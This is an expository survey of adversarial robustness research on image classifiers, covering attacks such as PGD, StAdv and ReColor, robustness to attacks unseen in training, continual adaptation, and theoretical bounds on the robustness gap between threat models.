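# Regularization and continual adaptation for robustness to unforeseen attacks

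## Threat models and attacks that are unknown at training time

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving the right output when someone alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The defence that has held up best for these models is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on pictures altered by an attack. This protects against the kinds of alteration used in training, but a real attacker can use another kind. Researchers have proposed two remedies. One adds a penalty during training so that the model loses less robustness when it faces an unknown kind of attack. The other retrains the model quickly once its developers know the new attack, but this risks erasing robustness the model already had.

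### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong class, and searched for the smallest change that would move each picture into that class. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes about one-sixteenth that size reduced it to 0%.

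Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made the search cheap. A network learns by lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture shows, for each pixel value, whether raising it or lowering it makes the loss grow. Their fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

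x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the parameters of the model and L the loss. One such step takes little enough computation to run throughout training. Training a digit classifier on clean and altered pictures with equal weight reduced its error on altered pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same maximum size left that error above 86%.

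One step is still a crude search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem. If N(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, the developer wants

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in N(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the altered version with the highest loss. The outer minimum is the developer's: find parameters that keep this worst loss low on average over the data. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a point in N(x), takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point of N(x) if the step has left the set, and repeats:

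xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the move back into N(x). Training then consists of running PGD on each batch of pictures and updating the model on whatever PGD has found.

To test this search, they started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, their network kept 46% accuracy under PGD. If the inner maximum is low, no alteration inside N(x) can do much harm, but the formula gives no assurance about alterations outside N(x).

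### The set and the search

N(x) is the threat model, and an attack is a procedure that searches it for adversarial examples. Several attacks can search the same threat model, and some search it badly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack, while clean accuracy is the same share on unaltered inputs. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can fail because the model is sound or because the search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

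*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced some failures of PGD to its fixed step size and usual loss function. In one CIFAR-10 defence, the model's logits (the raw scores it gives each class) were so large that the computer rounded the gradient to zero at almost every pixel, leaving PGD almost no gradient to use. Dividing all logits by a constant restored the gradient and let the attack work, without changing any of the model's decisions.

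AutoAttack runs four attacks with no settings to tune: two versions of PGD that choose their own step size, a third gradient-based attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs only the model's outputs. When it was tested on more than 50 models from 35 papers, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure in all but two cases, and by more than 10% for 13 models. AutoAttack has since become the accepted test for threat models of this type. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench has evaluated with it for one such threat model, and 20 for another.

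A defence needs to withstand attacks within its threat model even if its designers did not try them. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) makes this point about the Sabre defence, whose designers had called gradient-free attacks out of scope. An attacker who can compute gradients can also choose not to use them, so gradient-free attacks belong to the same threat model. If a better search within the threat model used in training breaks a defence, the original evaluation was weak, and the remedy is a stronger test.

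An unforeseen attack comes from a threat model that the developers did not use in training, so they could not have found it by searching the perturbations allowed in training. The threat model used in training is called the source, and the one the attacker uses later is called the target. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) gives the real example of online advertisers who alter pixels to get past ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. It also requires that the alteration leave the true label unchanged.

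### What attackers can change

Most research uses ℓp balls, which limit the size of the change to the list of pixel values.

- The ℓ∞ ball lets the attacker change every value by up to a fixed amount, on CIFAR-10 usually 8/255 of the full brightness range.
- The ℓ2 ball limits the square root of the sum of squared changes, usually to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The attacker can spread this budget thinly or spend it in one place.
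- The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes, which leaves room for large changes to a few values.

Even these simple sets do not contain one another at the usual sizes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 limit but exceeds the ℓ∞ limit about sixteenfold.

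Other alterations lie far outside all such balls and still look harmless. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel produces a large ℓ2 distance, but a person sees the same picture. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used this observation to build the attack StAdv, which gives each pixel a small displacement and penalises neighbouring pixels that move differently, so that the picture bends smoothly. StAdv succeeded 99.56% of the time against an undefended CIFAR-10 network.

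*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) presents ReColor, an attack that applies a single colour function to the whole image, so all pixels of one shade of red change to the same new shade. Because the change is uniform, it can be fairly large before anyone notices. Laidlaw and Feizi also proved, for greyscale images, that brightening or darkening the whole image and then adding small ℓ∞ changes produces images that neither threat model allows alone, so defending against each separately does not cover the combination.

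Kang and colleagues collected attacks of this sort into ImageNet-UA, a benchmark whose attacks developers are not supposed to train on. An expanded version of the paper with the same title, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), has eight core attacks. Each runs PGD on the settings of a visual effect instead of the pixel values.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts |
| --- | --- |
| Wood | Concentric waves laid over the picture |
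| Glitch | Shifts of the colour channels inside horizontal bars |
| JPEG | The numbers that encode the picture in compressed form |
| Gabor | The pattern of a noise texture that covers parts of the picture |
| Kaleidoscope | The colours and borders of polygons laid over the picture |
| Pixel | How coarse each block of the picture looks |
| Elastic | A smooth warp, adapted from StAdv |
| Snow | The intensity of individual snowflakes |

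Some robustness carries over to these attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues report that an ordinary ResNet-50, a common image network, averaged 1.6% accuracy over the eight attacks. After ℓ∞ training, the same network averaged 10.0% on them and kept 38.9% on ℓ∞ attacks. Stronger ℓ∞ training does not close this gap and may widen it. Kang and colleagues score a model by comparing it with one trained on the attack being tested. When they raised the size of the ℓ∞ changes in training from 4 to 32 brightness levels, the model's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its mean score on six other attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. In its post on this work, OpenAI concluded that robustness to a known distortion can reduce robustness to unforeseen ones.

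### One model under four attacks

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a large network on CIFAR-10 using PGD perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.5, then attacked it in four ways.

| Test | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Clean pictures | 91.17% |
| ℓ2, the attack used in training | 69.7% |
| ReColor | 44.94% |
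| ℓ∞ | 28.41% |
| StAdv | 2.08% |
| Union of the four attacks | 1.24% |

Union accuracy is the share of pictures that the model classifies correctly under every attack in the set, so it cannot exceed the accuracy under the strongest attack. It is the right measure for security because an attacker will use whichever attack works. The average accuracy over the four attacks would be about 36%, which would hide the failure.

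Under StAdv, this robust model's accuracy is 2.08%, below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. Weak testing can't explain this result, because a better search for adversarial examples could only lower the accuracy. The model had not trained on ReColor's colour shifts either, yet it kept nearly 45% accuracy against them, so the name of an attack is a poor guide to how much robustness will carry over.

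*Auto-ART* (2026) summarises MultiRobustBench, a benchmark of 16 defended models under nine attacks at 20 strengths each, where worst-case robustness was below random guessing. Text filters can also be weaker against attacks they weren't trained on. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares a spam filter trained on a few attacks, including one that inserts characters into the message, with a filter trained on all of them. The first filter was at most 2.3 percentage points behind on five unseen attacks from the same family as character insertion, but 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs, which replace letters with lookalike symbols.

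### Continual adaptive robustness

Defences tend to be designed against particular attacks, and *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) describes the resulting cycle, in which an attacker needs only one undefended route. In *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) propose aiming instead for defences that include a way to recover after an attack succeeds. The usual definition of robustness treats defence as a one-round game in which the developer trains and deploys a model and the attacker then attacks it. It includes no next step if the attacker wins.

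In the hardest version of the problem, the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment, without the originals or correct labels, and the attacker can submit misleading inputs to corrupt the model's update. The simpler version, called continual adaptive robustness, assumes that the defender learns the definition of each new threat model at some point and can generate examples of it from the original training data. This assumption is realistic when a research group publishes an attack or a company's own security team finds one, but less so when an attacker finds one and keeps it secret.

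The 2025 paper by Dai and colleagues gives the definition in a compact form. K(t) is the set of attacks that the defender knows at time t, and the loss of the model then in use is its expected loss when, for each input, the worst attack in K(t) strikes. If the loss is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this equals 1 minus union accuracy over K(t). The definition then sets a grace period Δt and two tolerated losses, with 0 < δ_known < δ_unknown:

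- If a new attack has entered K(t) within the last Δt, the loss must be at most δ_unknown.
- At all other times it must be at most δ_known.

On the day the developers of the ℓ2 model above learn of StAdv, K(t) contains ℓ2 and StAdv, union accuracy is at most 2.08%, and the loss is at least 0.979. The model can therefore meet the first condition only if δ_unknown is at least 0.979, which is too lax to be meaningful. The condition also ignores attacks that only the attacker knows, because they are not yet in K(t). The 2024 version tracks the attacker's knowledge separately and limits the loss on those attacks too. It also requires good clean accuracy at all times.

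A developer can retrain from scratch on all known attacks whenever a new one appears, but this is slow and so needs a large Δt. Alternatively, the developer can train one model for broad robustness and never update it, which takes no time after a new attack but, with present methods, leaves the loss on known attacks high. Most work on the problem tries to improve one of the three quantities. Regularization adds a penalty during training and aims to reduce δ_unknown by keeping the loss low before anyone has responded to a new attack. Fast fine-tuning aims to shorten Δt by training the existing model for a short further round. Fine-tuning on a new attack tends to weaken robustness to earlier ones, which is called forgetting, so other methods try to prevent this and keep the loss within δ_known on the whole set of known attacks.

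The evidence for these methods includes theorems, experiments, and deployment reports. A theorem bounds the loss for every case that meets its assumptions, an experiment measures the loss for the attacks tested, and a deployment report records how a system performed against real attackers.

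## Theory of the robustness lost to a stronger attack

A model's loss stays the same or rises when the attacker has a larger threat model than the one used in training. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) proved an upper bound on this rise, to their knowledge the first of its kind. The bound depends on how far the attack can move the features the model computes from an image. They needed a further assumption linking the known attack to the unknown one to make the bound usable during training.

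### A target that contains the source

Write ℓ(f(x′), y) for the loss of a model f on one altered picture x′ with correct label y. The expected loss under a threat model N is the average, over the data, of the worst loss in N(x):

L(f, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

The developer trains against the source S, and the attacker uses the target T. Dai and colleagues call the adversary foreseen if T(x) lies inside S(x) for almost every image. The maximum loss over a subset cannot exceed the maximum over the full set, so L(f, T) ≤ L(f, S), and a low source loss guarantees a low target loss. They call the adversary unforeseen if T(x) strictly contains S(x). Then L(f, T) ≥ L(f, S), and the definition does not limit the difference between the two losses.

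This is stricter than the usual sense of "unforeseen", which covers any threat model left out of training. The ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 and the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 fit neither definition, because neither ball contains the other. For such pairs, the framework takes T to be the union of the source and new threat models. The loss on the union is at least as high as the loss on the new threat model alone, so an upper bound on the first is also an upper bound on the second.

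A developer can only measure the source loss on a finite sample. If L̂(f, S) is the average over m training pictures, the distance between this measurement and the loss that matters splits into two parts:

L(f, T) − L̂(f, S) = [ L(f, T) − L(f, S) ] + [ L(f, S) − L̂(f, S) ]

The second bracket is the sample gap, which is ordinary overfitting under a known attack and had already been bounded by earlier theorems. The first bracket is the threat-model gap, which can remain even with unlimited training data. For one CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the loss was 0.93 at that size and 2.44 at twice the size, a threat-model gap of about 1.5. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. At the larger size, the network's loss was higher than the 2.30 it would have had by giving all ten classes equal probability.

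No model can withstand an attacker who may replace the whole picture, so the formal definition of generalization allows a different gap for each target T. A training algorithm generalizes to T if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training sample, L(f, T) ≤ L(f, S) + ε(T, m). The allowed gap ε(T, m) should be small for changes that people cannot see and may be infinite for unreasonable targets.

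### Variation and the bound

The theorem treats a model as two parts in sequence. A feature extractor h turns the picture into a list of numbers, the features, and a top classifier g turns the features into a score for each class. An attack can change the output only by moving the features. Variation measures how far it can move them:

V(h, N) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x₁, x₂ in N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

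Both x₁ and x₂ may be altered pictures, so variation measures the full width of the region the features can reach. The developer chooses where to divide the network into h and g. In most of their experiments, Dai and colleagues put the whole network into h, so the features are the logits and g leaves them unchanged.

The idea of a feature's variation comes from research on models that must work on new kinds of data. *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) defined it as the largest difference, within one class, between the feature's distributions in two training domains, such as photographs and drawings. The adversarial version compares altered copies of a single picture, so a developer can estimate it during training with the same kind of gradient search that finds adversarial examples.

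The proof needs two limits on how quickly things change. The loss must be ρ-Lipschitz, which means that moving the model's output by a distance r changes the loss by at most ρr. The top classifier must be σ-Lipschitz in the same sense. For cross-entropy computed from logits, ρ is √2, or about 1.41, and a top classifier that does nothing has σ = 1. The starting point is the definition of the gap:

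L(f, T) − L(f, S) = E [ max over x₁ in T(x) of ℓ(f(x₁), y) − max over x₂ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x₂), y) ]

1. Subtracting the highest source loss gives at most what one gets by subtracting the loss at any other x₂ in S(x). The gap is therefore at most E [ max over x₁ in T(x), x₂ in S(x) of ℓ(f(x₁), y) − ℓ(f(x₂), y) ].
2. Because the loss is ρ-Lipschitz, this is at most ρ · E [ max ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂ ], over the same x₁ and x₂.
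3. Because g is σ-Lipschitz, this is at most ρσ · E [ max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ].
4. S(x) lies inside T(x), so letting x₂ range over all of T(x) can only raise the maximum. The expression becomes ρσ · V(h, T).

This gives the core of Theorem 4.2:

L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρσ · V(h, T)

The full theorem also accounts for the randomness of the training sample. If training produces a model with V(h, T) ≤ ε(T, m) with probability at least 1 − δ, then with the same probability the gap is at most ρσ · ε(T, m). The proof uses containment only in step 4, and in 2025 Dai and colleagues proved a related bound without it.

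If the logits have a variation of 0.5 over the target, for example, the cross-entropy can rise by at most 0.71. The theorem does not bound robust accuracy directly, because the loss that counts errors jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so is not Lipschitz. But a bound on the cross-entropy also limits the share of errors. A model that misclassifies a picture gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy on that picture is at least 0.69. The share of errors is therefore at most the average cross-entropy divided by 0.69. A target loss of 0.35 would guarantee a robust accuracy of about 50%, and a loss above 0.69 guarantees nothing. The network above had a loss of 0.93 on the source alone, so the theorem could not guarantee it any accuracy on a larger target.

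### From source variation to target variation

A developer who does not know T cannot compute V(h, T), but can estimate V(h, S). The link between them is an expansion function s, which Dai and colleagues also took from Ye and colleagues. It must satisfy three conditions:

- s is increasing, and s(v) ≥ v for every v ≥ 0.
- s(0) = 0, and s(v) approaches 0 as v does.
- V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that the model class allows.

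If such a function exists, substituting it into the theorem gives Corollary 4.4:

L(f, T) − L(f, S) ≤ ρσ · s(V(h, S))

The developer does not know the shape of s either, because it depends on T, but s is increasing for every target that has one. Reducing V(h, S) from 2 to 1, for example, replaces s(2) with s(1) in the bound, and s(1) is no larger than s(2). The developer can therefore lower the bound for all these targets at once using only the source. For this reason, variation regularization adds a penalty on V(h, S) to adversarial training. The corollary does not guarantee that the gap itself will shrink each time, because a gap far below the bound can move either way.

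The third condition is the hardest to meet. If S and T are the same, s(v) = v works. If S(x) contains only the unaltered picture x, every extractor has zero source variation, because there is nothing to compare. s(0) would then have to be at least V(h, T), which is positive for any extractor whose output changes under the attack. No expansion function satisfies this, so the corollary gives no bound for a developer who trains without attacks. The only solution is to restrict the model class, for instance to extractors with a constant output, for which s(v) = v works.

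### A linear example

Dai and colleagues proved in Theorem 4.7 that an expansion function exists for linear feature extractors, h(x) = Wx + b, when the source is an ℓp ball and the target is the union of that ball with an ℓq ball of any radius. The theorem assumes that the condition number of W, the ratio of its largest singular value a_max to its smallest a_min, is at most some finite B. Singular values measure how strongly W stretches vectors in different directions. The proof bounds the target variation from above using a_max and the source variation from below using a_min. Dividing the first bound by the second gives a linear expansion function, s(v) = cv, whose slope c depends on B, the two radii and sometimes the number of pixel values.

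Two points in an ℓ2 ball of radius r are at most 2r apart, and W stretches their difference by a factor of at most a_max. If we ignore the limits on pixel brightness, some pair of points reaches both maxima, so V = 2r · a_max. Going from radius 0.5 to radius 1 therefore doubles the variation, which gives s(v) = 2v.

If the source is still the ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 but the target also includes the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, the loss can be bounded in the same way. Points in the ℓ∞ ball have ℓ2 norm at most √3072 · 8/255 ≈ 1.74, so both balls fit inside an ℓ2 ball of that radius, and V(h, T) is at most 3.48 · a_max. The source variation is 2 · 0.5 · a_max = a_max, so s(v) = 3.48v suffices.

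Suppose a_max is 0.2 and the features are the logits. The source variation is 0.2, the target variation is at most 0.70, and the cross-entropy can rise by at most √2 · 0.70, or about 0.98. Halving every entry of W, which the developer can do without knowing anything about the ℓ∞ ball, halves the source variation and lowers the limit on the cross-entropy increase to about 0.49.

The growth in variation depends on the feature. The table gives the growth factor for two simple features, first with the ℓ2 ball as the source and then with the roles reversed.

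| Source | Added to the target | Sum of all pixel values | A single pixel value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 3.48 | 1 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 1 | 15.9 |

An ℓ∞ attacker changes the sum of the pixels by shifting every pixel in the same direction, while an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate its whole perturbation on one pixel. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations can therefore leave features that depend on a few pixels more vulnerable to an unforeseen ℓ2 attack.

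None of these factors contains the condition number. Each ball lets the attacker push in the direction that W stretches most, so a_max appears in both the source and the target variation and cancels. The general formula in the proof of Theorem 4.7 is looser, giving a slope of at least 55 for the second row of the table, where 15.9 is enough for every W.

Dai and colleagues also measured the slope for 100 random linear extractors, with an ℓ2 source of radius 0.01 and an ℓ∞ target of radius 0.05. For inputs with 25 values, the calculation above gives an upper limit of 25, and the smallest slope that covered all the extractors was about 21. For inputs with 100 values, the limit is 50 and the smallest such slope was about 39.

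### Why neural networks are harder

Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether expansion functions exist for neural networks. They found straight lines that lay above the variation they measured in trained networks, but the third condition covers every network in the class, including those nobody has trained.

For a class that contains all networks built from the usual units, a small counterexample shows that the condition can fail. Suppose each input is a single number, half the inputs are 0 with label A, and half are 10 with label B. The source lets the attacker move an input by up to 0.5, and the target by up to 1. Take the feature

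h(x) = 2 · max(0, x − 0.5) − 2 · max(0, x − 1)

which a network with two hidden units can compute. It is 0 up to x = 0.5, climbs to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The model answers B when h(x) is above one half. Within the source, the feature is constant around both inputs, so the source variation is zero and the model makes no errors. Under the target, the attacker can move 0 to 1 and turn every A into a B, so robust accuracy falls to 50%. The target variation is 0.5, and no s with s(0) = 0 can reach it.

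A network can thus be perfectly flat over the source and still fail just outside it. Any guarantee for networks requires either a restriction on the class, such as a limit on how sharply the features can bend, or evidence that training does not produce networks like this one.

Ye and colleagues met the same difficulty with new domains. They computed variation for about 2 million features from networks trained on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects in several styles. Some features hardly varied across the training domains but varied a lot across all domains, so no expansion function existed. Many of these features had low informativeness, meaning that they separated the classes poorly. When Ye and colleagues kept only features above a minimum informativeness, an expansion function did exist for the features they had measured.

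Dai and colleagues left this requirement out of their definition. Adding it would not help the two-unit network, because that network's feature separates A from B perfectly on the source. Ye and colleagues give a similar case in which informativeness does not help. In every training domain, images of one digit have a red background and images of another have a blue one, and the colours swap in the new domains. Colour is therefore informative and perfectly stable across the training domains, but it predicts the wrong digit in the new ones.

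### The constant classifier

The bound limits how much robustness a model loses, not how many errors it makes. For example, a classifier that gives the same logits for every picture has zero variation over every threat model and zero gap, so it satisfies the theorem. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% with or without an attack, which is still higher than the ℓ2-trained network's accuracy under StAdv.

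*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the useless classifier even has the lowest possible robust error. The inputs lie on a line and the correct label switches every ε, while the attacker can move an input by up to ε. The paper splits robust error into natural error, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong. Boundary error is the threat-model gap when the source contains only the unaltered input and the loss counts errors.

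| | Perfect on unaltered inputs | Always answers "positive" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural error | 0 | 1/2 |
| Boundary error | 1 | 0 |
| Robust error | 1 | 1/2 |

A milder version of the problem affects ordinary networks. Dividing all logits by ten divides the variation by ten but changes none of the model's decisions, so its robust accuracy does not change. Low variation is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the source loss is also low. The loss on the target is at most L(f, S) + ρσ · s(V(h, S)), and a penalty strong enough to flatten the model's outputs will raise the first term, so training has to minimise the source loss and the variation together.

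### How loose the bound is

Dai and colleagues warn that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict the loss under an unforeseen attack poorly. Part of the looseness comes from step 4 of the proof, which removes the source from the result. If S and T are identical, the gap is zero, but ρσ · V(h, T) is usually positive.

A tighter bound in the same paper depends on the source S as well as the target T. It uses the directed Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance in feature space from any point in T(x) to its nearest point in S(x). This distance is zero when S and T are equal. In the linear example with ℓ2 radii of 0.5 and 1, it is 0.5 · a_max, while the target variation is 2 · a_max, so the tighter bound is four times smaller. Computing it requires knowing T, so it can help explain why some targets are harder than others, but it gives the developer nothing to train on.

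They also tested the corollary's predictions on CIFAR-10 networks, using slopes fitted to trained models. For the network with a loss of 0.93 on ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, the predicted loss at 16/255 was 12.85 and the measured loss was 2.44, so the predicted gap between the two attacks was about eight times the real one. For a network trained with a variation penalty, the predicted loss was 3.64 and the measured loss was 1.76. This prediction was closer partly because a small source variation leaves less room for error.

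The prediction was too low in two cases, both with an ℓ2 source of radius 0.5 and an ℓ2 target of radius 1. The predicted losses were 1.91 and 1.16, and the measured losses were 1.93 and 1.51. A valid upper bound cannot be lower than the loss an attack has achieved, so at least one number used in each prediction must have been too small. Measured variation is a likely cause, because a gradient search can miss the pair of pictures whose features lie farthest apart and so tends to underestimate variation. A developer who puts measured values into the corollary therefore gets an estimate of the target loss without a guarantee.

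### Learners that can query the attacker

The expansion function is an assumption about an attacker whom the developer has never seen. Without such an assumption or further information, the developer cannot tell from the training data which model is robust. The following example is adapted from *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* by Lechner, Pathak and Urner. Half the inputs are −3 with one label, half are 3 with the other, and the model separates them with a threshold. If the attacker can move the left input by 5 and the right one by 0.5, the threshold must lie between 2 and 2.5. If the two distances are swapped, it must lie between −2.5 and −2. The training data are the same in both cases, and no threshold works for both.

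Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, give the learner access to the attacker instead. Their perfect attack oracle takes a model and a labelled example, and either confirms that no allowed alteration fools the model or returns one that does. The simplest of their algorithms, CycleRobust, needs no description of the threat model. It queries the oracle on each training example, and whenever the oracle returns an alteration, it adds that alteration to the training data and updates the model. It stops after a full pass in which the oracle returns no alterations.

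Learning with the oracle is possible for every threat model if and only if the model class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner when examples arrive one at a time and some model in the class fits them all. Montasser and colleagues also proved that the minimum number of queries a learner needs grows with d, even if it has the exact distribution of the unaltered data, so more clean data cannot replace information about the attacker.

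Real attack programs are not perfect oracles, so Montasser and colleagues also studied a learner that faces an actual attacker, who may be weak or change methods over time. After each successful attack, the learner sees the altered input and its correct label, and updates. If some model in the class withstands the whole threat model, a suitable learner is successfully attacked at most d times in total. This guarantee covers only adaptation after attacks succeed, and d can be enormous. A network with 10 million 32-bit parameters can take at most 2 to the power of 320 million forms, which guarantees only that d is at most 320 million. Montasser and colleagues also say that their methods may not be easy to implement at this stage.

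Lechner and colleagues studied learning with partial knowledge of the threat model, for example when it is a ball of known type but unknown radius. Such threat models are nested, like the source and target in the 2022 framework. If some model in the class is perfectly robust at the true radius, training data alone are enough for any class with finite VC dimension, a weaker requirement than finite Littlestone dimension. The learner finds the largest radius at which some model still fits all the training examples robustly. It outputs a majority vote over several models, because a single model that fits these examples robustly can still fail on new ones. If no model is perfectly robust at the true radius, this guarantee fails even for some very simple classes. A perfect attack oracle restores the guarantee, because it lets the learner test which candidate radii are large enough.

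## Theory of the gap between any two attacks

The 2022 theorem assumes that the target threat model contains the source, and it can be used in training only if an expansion function links the two. In 2025 Dai and colleagues proved a bound that needs neither assumption. It compares one model's losses under any two attacks, using how far each attack can move the model's logits from their values on the unaltered image. But without an expansion function, the bound depends directly on the effect of the unknown attack.

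### Theorem 3.1

Let h be a network that turns a picture into logits, and let C₁ and C₂ be any two threat models. The logit shift of a picture x under a threat model C is the largest distance that an allowed alteration can move the logits:

r(x, C) = max over x′ in C(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂

Write R(C) for the average of r(x, C) over a sample of n pictures. The theorem requires a loss that is M₁-Lipschitz in the logits (M₁ is the constant called ρ in the 2022 theorem) and that always lies between 0 and M₂. Number the threat models so that C₁ has the higher expected loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample,

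L(h, C₁) − L(h, C₂) ≤ M₁ · [ R(C₁) + R(C₂) ] + D, where D = M₂ · √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

The proof adapts a result by Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, who compared a model's loss under one attack with its loss on clean inputs. It has four steps:

1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to fall from its expected value. It lets the average gap on the n pictures stand in for the expected gap, at a cost of D.
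2. For each picture x, let a be the alteration in C₁(x) with the highest loss and b the one in C₂(x). Because the loss is M₁-Lipschitz, the two losses differ by at most M₁ · ‖h(a) − h(b)‖₂.
3. By the triangle inequality, going from h(a) to h(b) by way of h(x) is never shorter than going directly, so ‖h(a) − h(b)‖₂ ≤ ‖h(a) − h(x)‖₂ + ‖h(b) − h(x)‖₂.
4. These two distances are at most r(x, C₁) and r(x, C₂). Averaging over the sample gives the theorem.

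The sampling term is small for a large data set. For a loss that counts errors, M₂ is 1, so with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, D is √(3.69 / 100,000), or about 0.006.

### What the triangle inequality costs

Cianfarani (2026), in *Privacy and Security in Responsive Environments*, restates the theorem with a fuller proof and takes it to imply that a model is similarly robust to two attacks if they are close together in its representation space. Step 2 supports this reading, but the final bound is weaker because step 3 measures each attack's distance from the clean picture. For example, if two attacks both move the logits five units in the same direction, they reach the same point and the gap is zero, but the bound is still 10 · M₁.

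Similarity between whole networks also doesn't reliably predict which attacks a network will resist. Cianfarani used a statistic called CKA to compare the internal representations of networks trained on different attacks. The ℓ∞-trained network was much more similar to the ℓ2-trained network than to the one trained on Gabor noise, but the ℓ∞-trained network was more robust to Gabor attacks than to ℓ2 attacks.

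Nern and colleagues measured how loose the one-attack version of the bound is. They took two adversarially pretrained networks, put a new linear layer on top of each, and tested them on three new data sets. Their bound uses the shift in the features below the last layer, multiplied by the size of that layer's weights. For a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, the attack raised the cross-entropy by 0.74, while the bound was about 8.6. Across the six combinations of network and data set, the bound was about 12 to 55 times the measured increase.

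Their second theorem does not use the loss and gives a condition for each picture. Applied to logits, it guarantees that the prediction stays the same if the logit shift is smaller than the top class's lead over the runner-up, divided by √2. In the CIFAR-10 test above, their feature version of this condition certified 13.4% of the pictures, while 42.2% survived the attack.

### Union loss and clean accuracy

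Corollary 3.2 compares the union loss, in which the attacker picks the worse of the two attacks for each picture, with the clean loss L(h). The right-hand side is the same as before:

L(h, C₁ ∪ C₂) − L(h) ≤ M₁ · [ R(C₁) + R(C₂) ] + D

The proof is shorter because one of the two points is already the clean image. For each image, the worst perturbation comes from one of the two threat models, so the bound needs only the larger of the two shifts. The corollary uses their sum instead, which can double the bound.

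If both threat models contain the unaltered picture, as ℓp balls do, the four losses have a fixed order:

L(h) ≤ L(h, C₂) ≤ L(h, C₁) ≤ L(h, C₁ ∪ C₂)

The corollary therefore limits the gap between any two of them, including the one in Theorem 3.1. The same order gives a tighter version of the theorem. The gap between the attacks cannot exceed the gap between C₁ and clean pictures, so

L(h, C₁) − L(h, C₂) ≤ M₁ · R(C₁) + D

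The linear example from the 2022 theory shows how the bounds differ. Its features scale an input change by at most 0.2, which gives a logit shift of 0.1 under the ℓ2 attack and at most 0.35 under the ℓ∞ attack. Without D, Theorem 3.1 limits the rise in cross-entropy to 0.63, and the tighter version to 0.49. The 2022 theorem gave a limit of 0.98.

The gap can close when the union loss falls or when the clean loss rises, so the corollary does not determine how much clean accuracy a model loses by becoming robust. Cianfarani takes it to imply that performance on clean data "can be controlled for". Dai and colleagues cite it as consistent with the lower clean accuracy of their regularized models.

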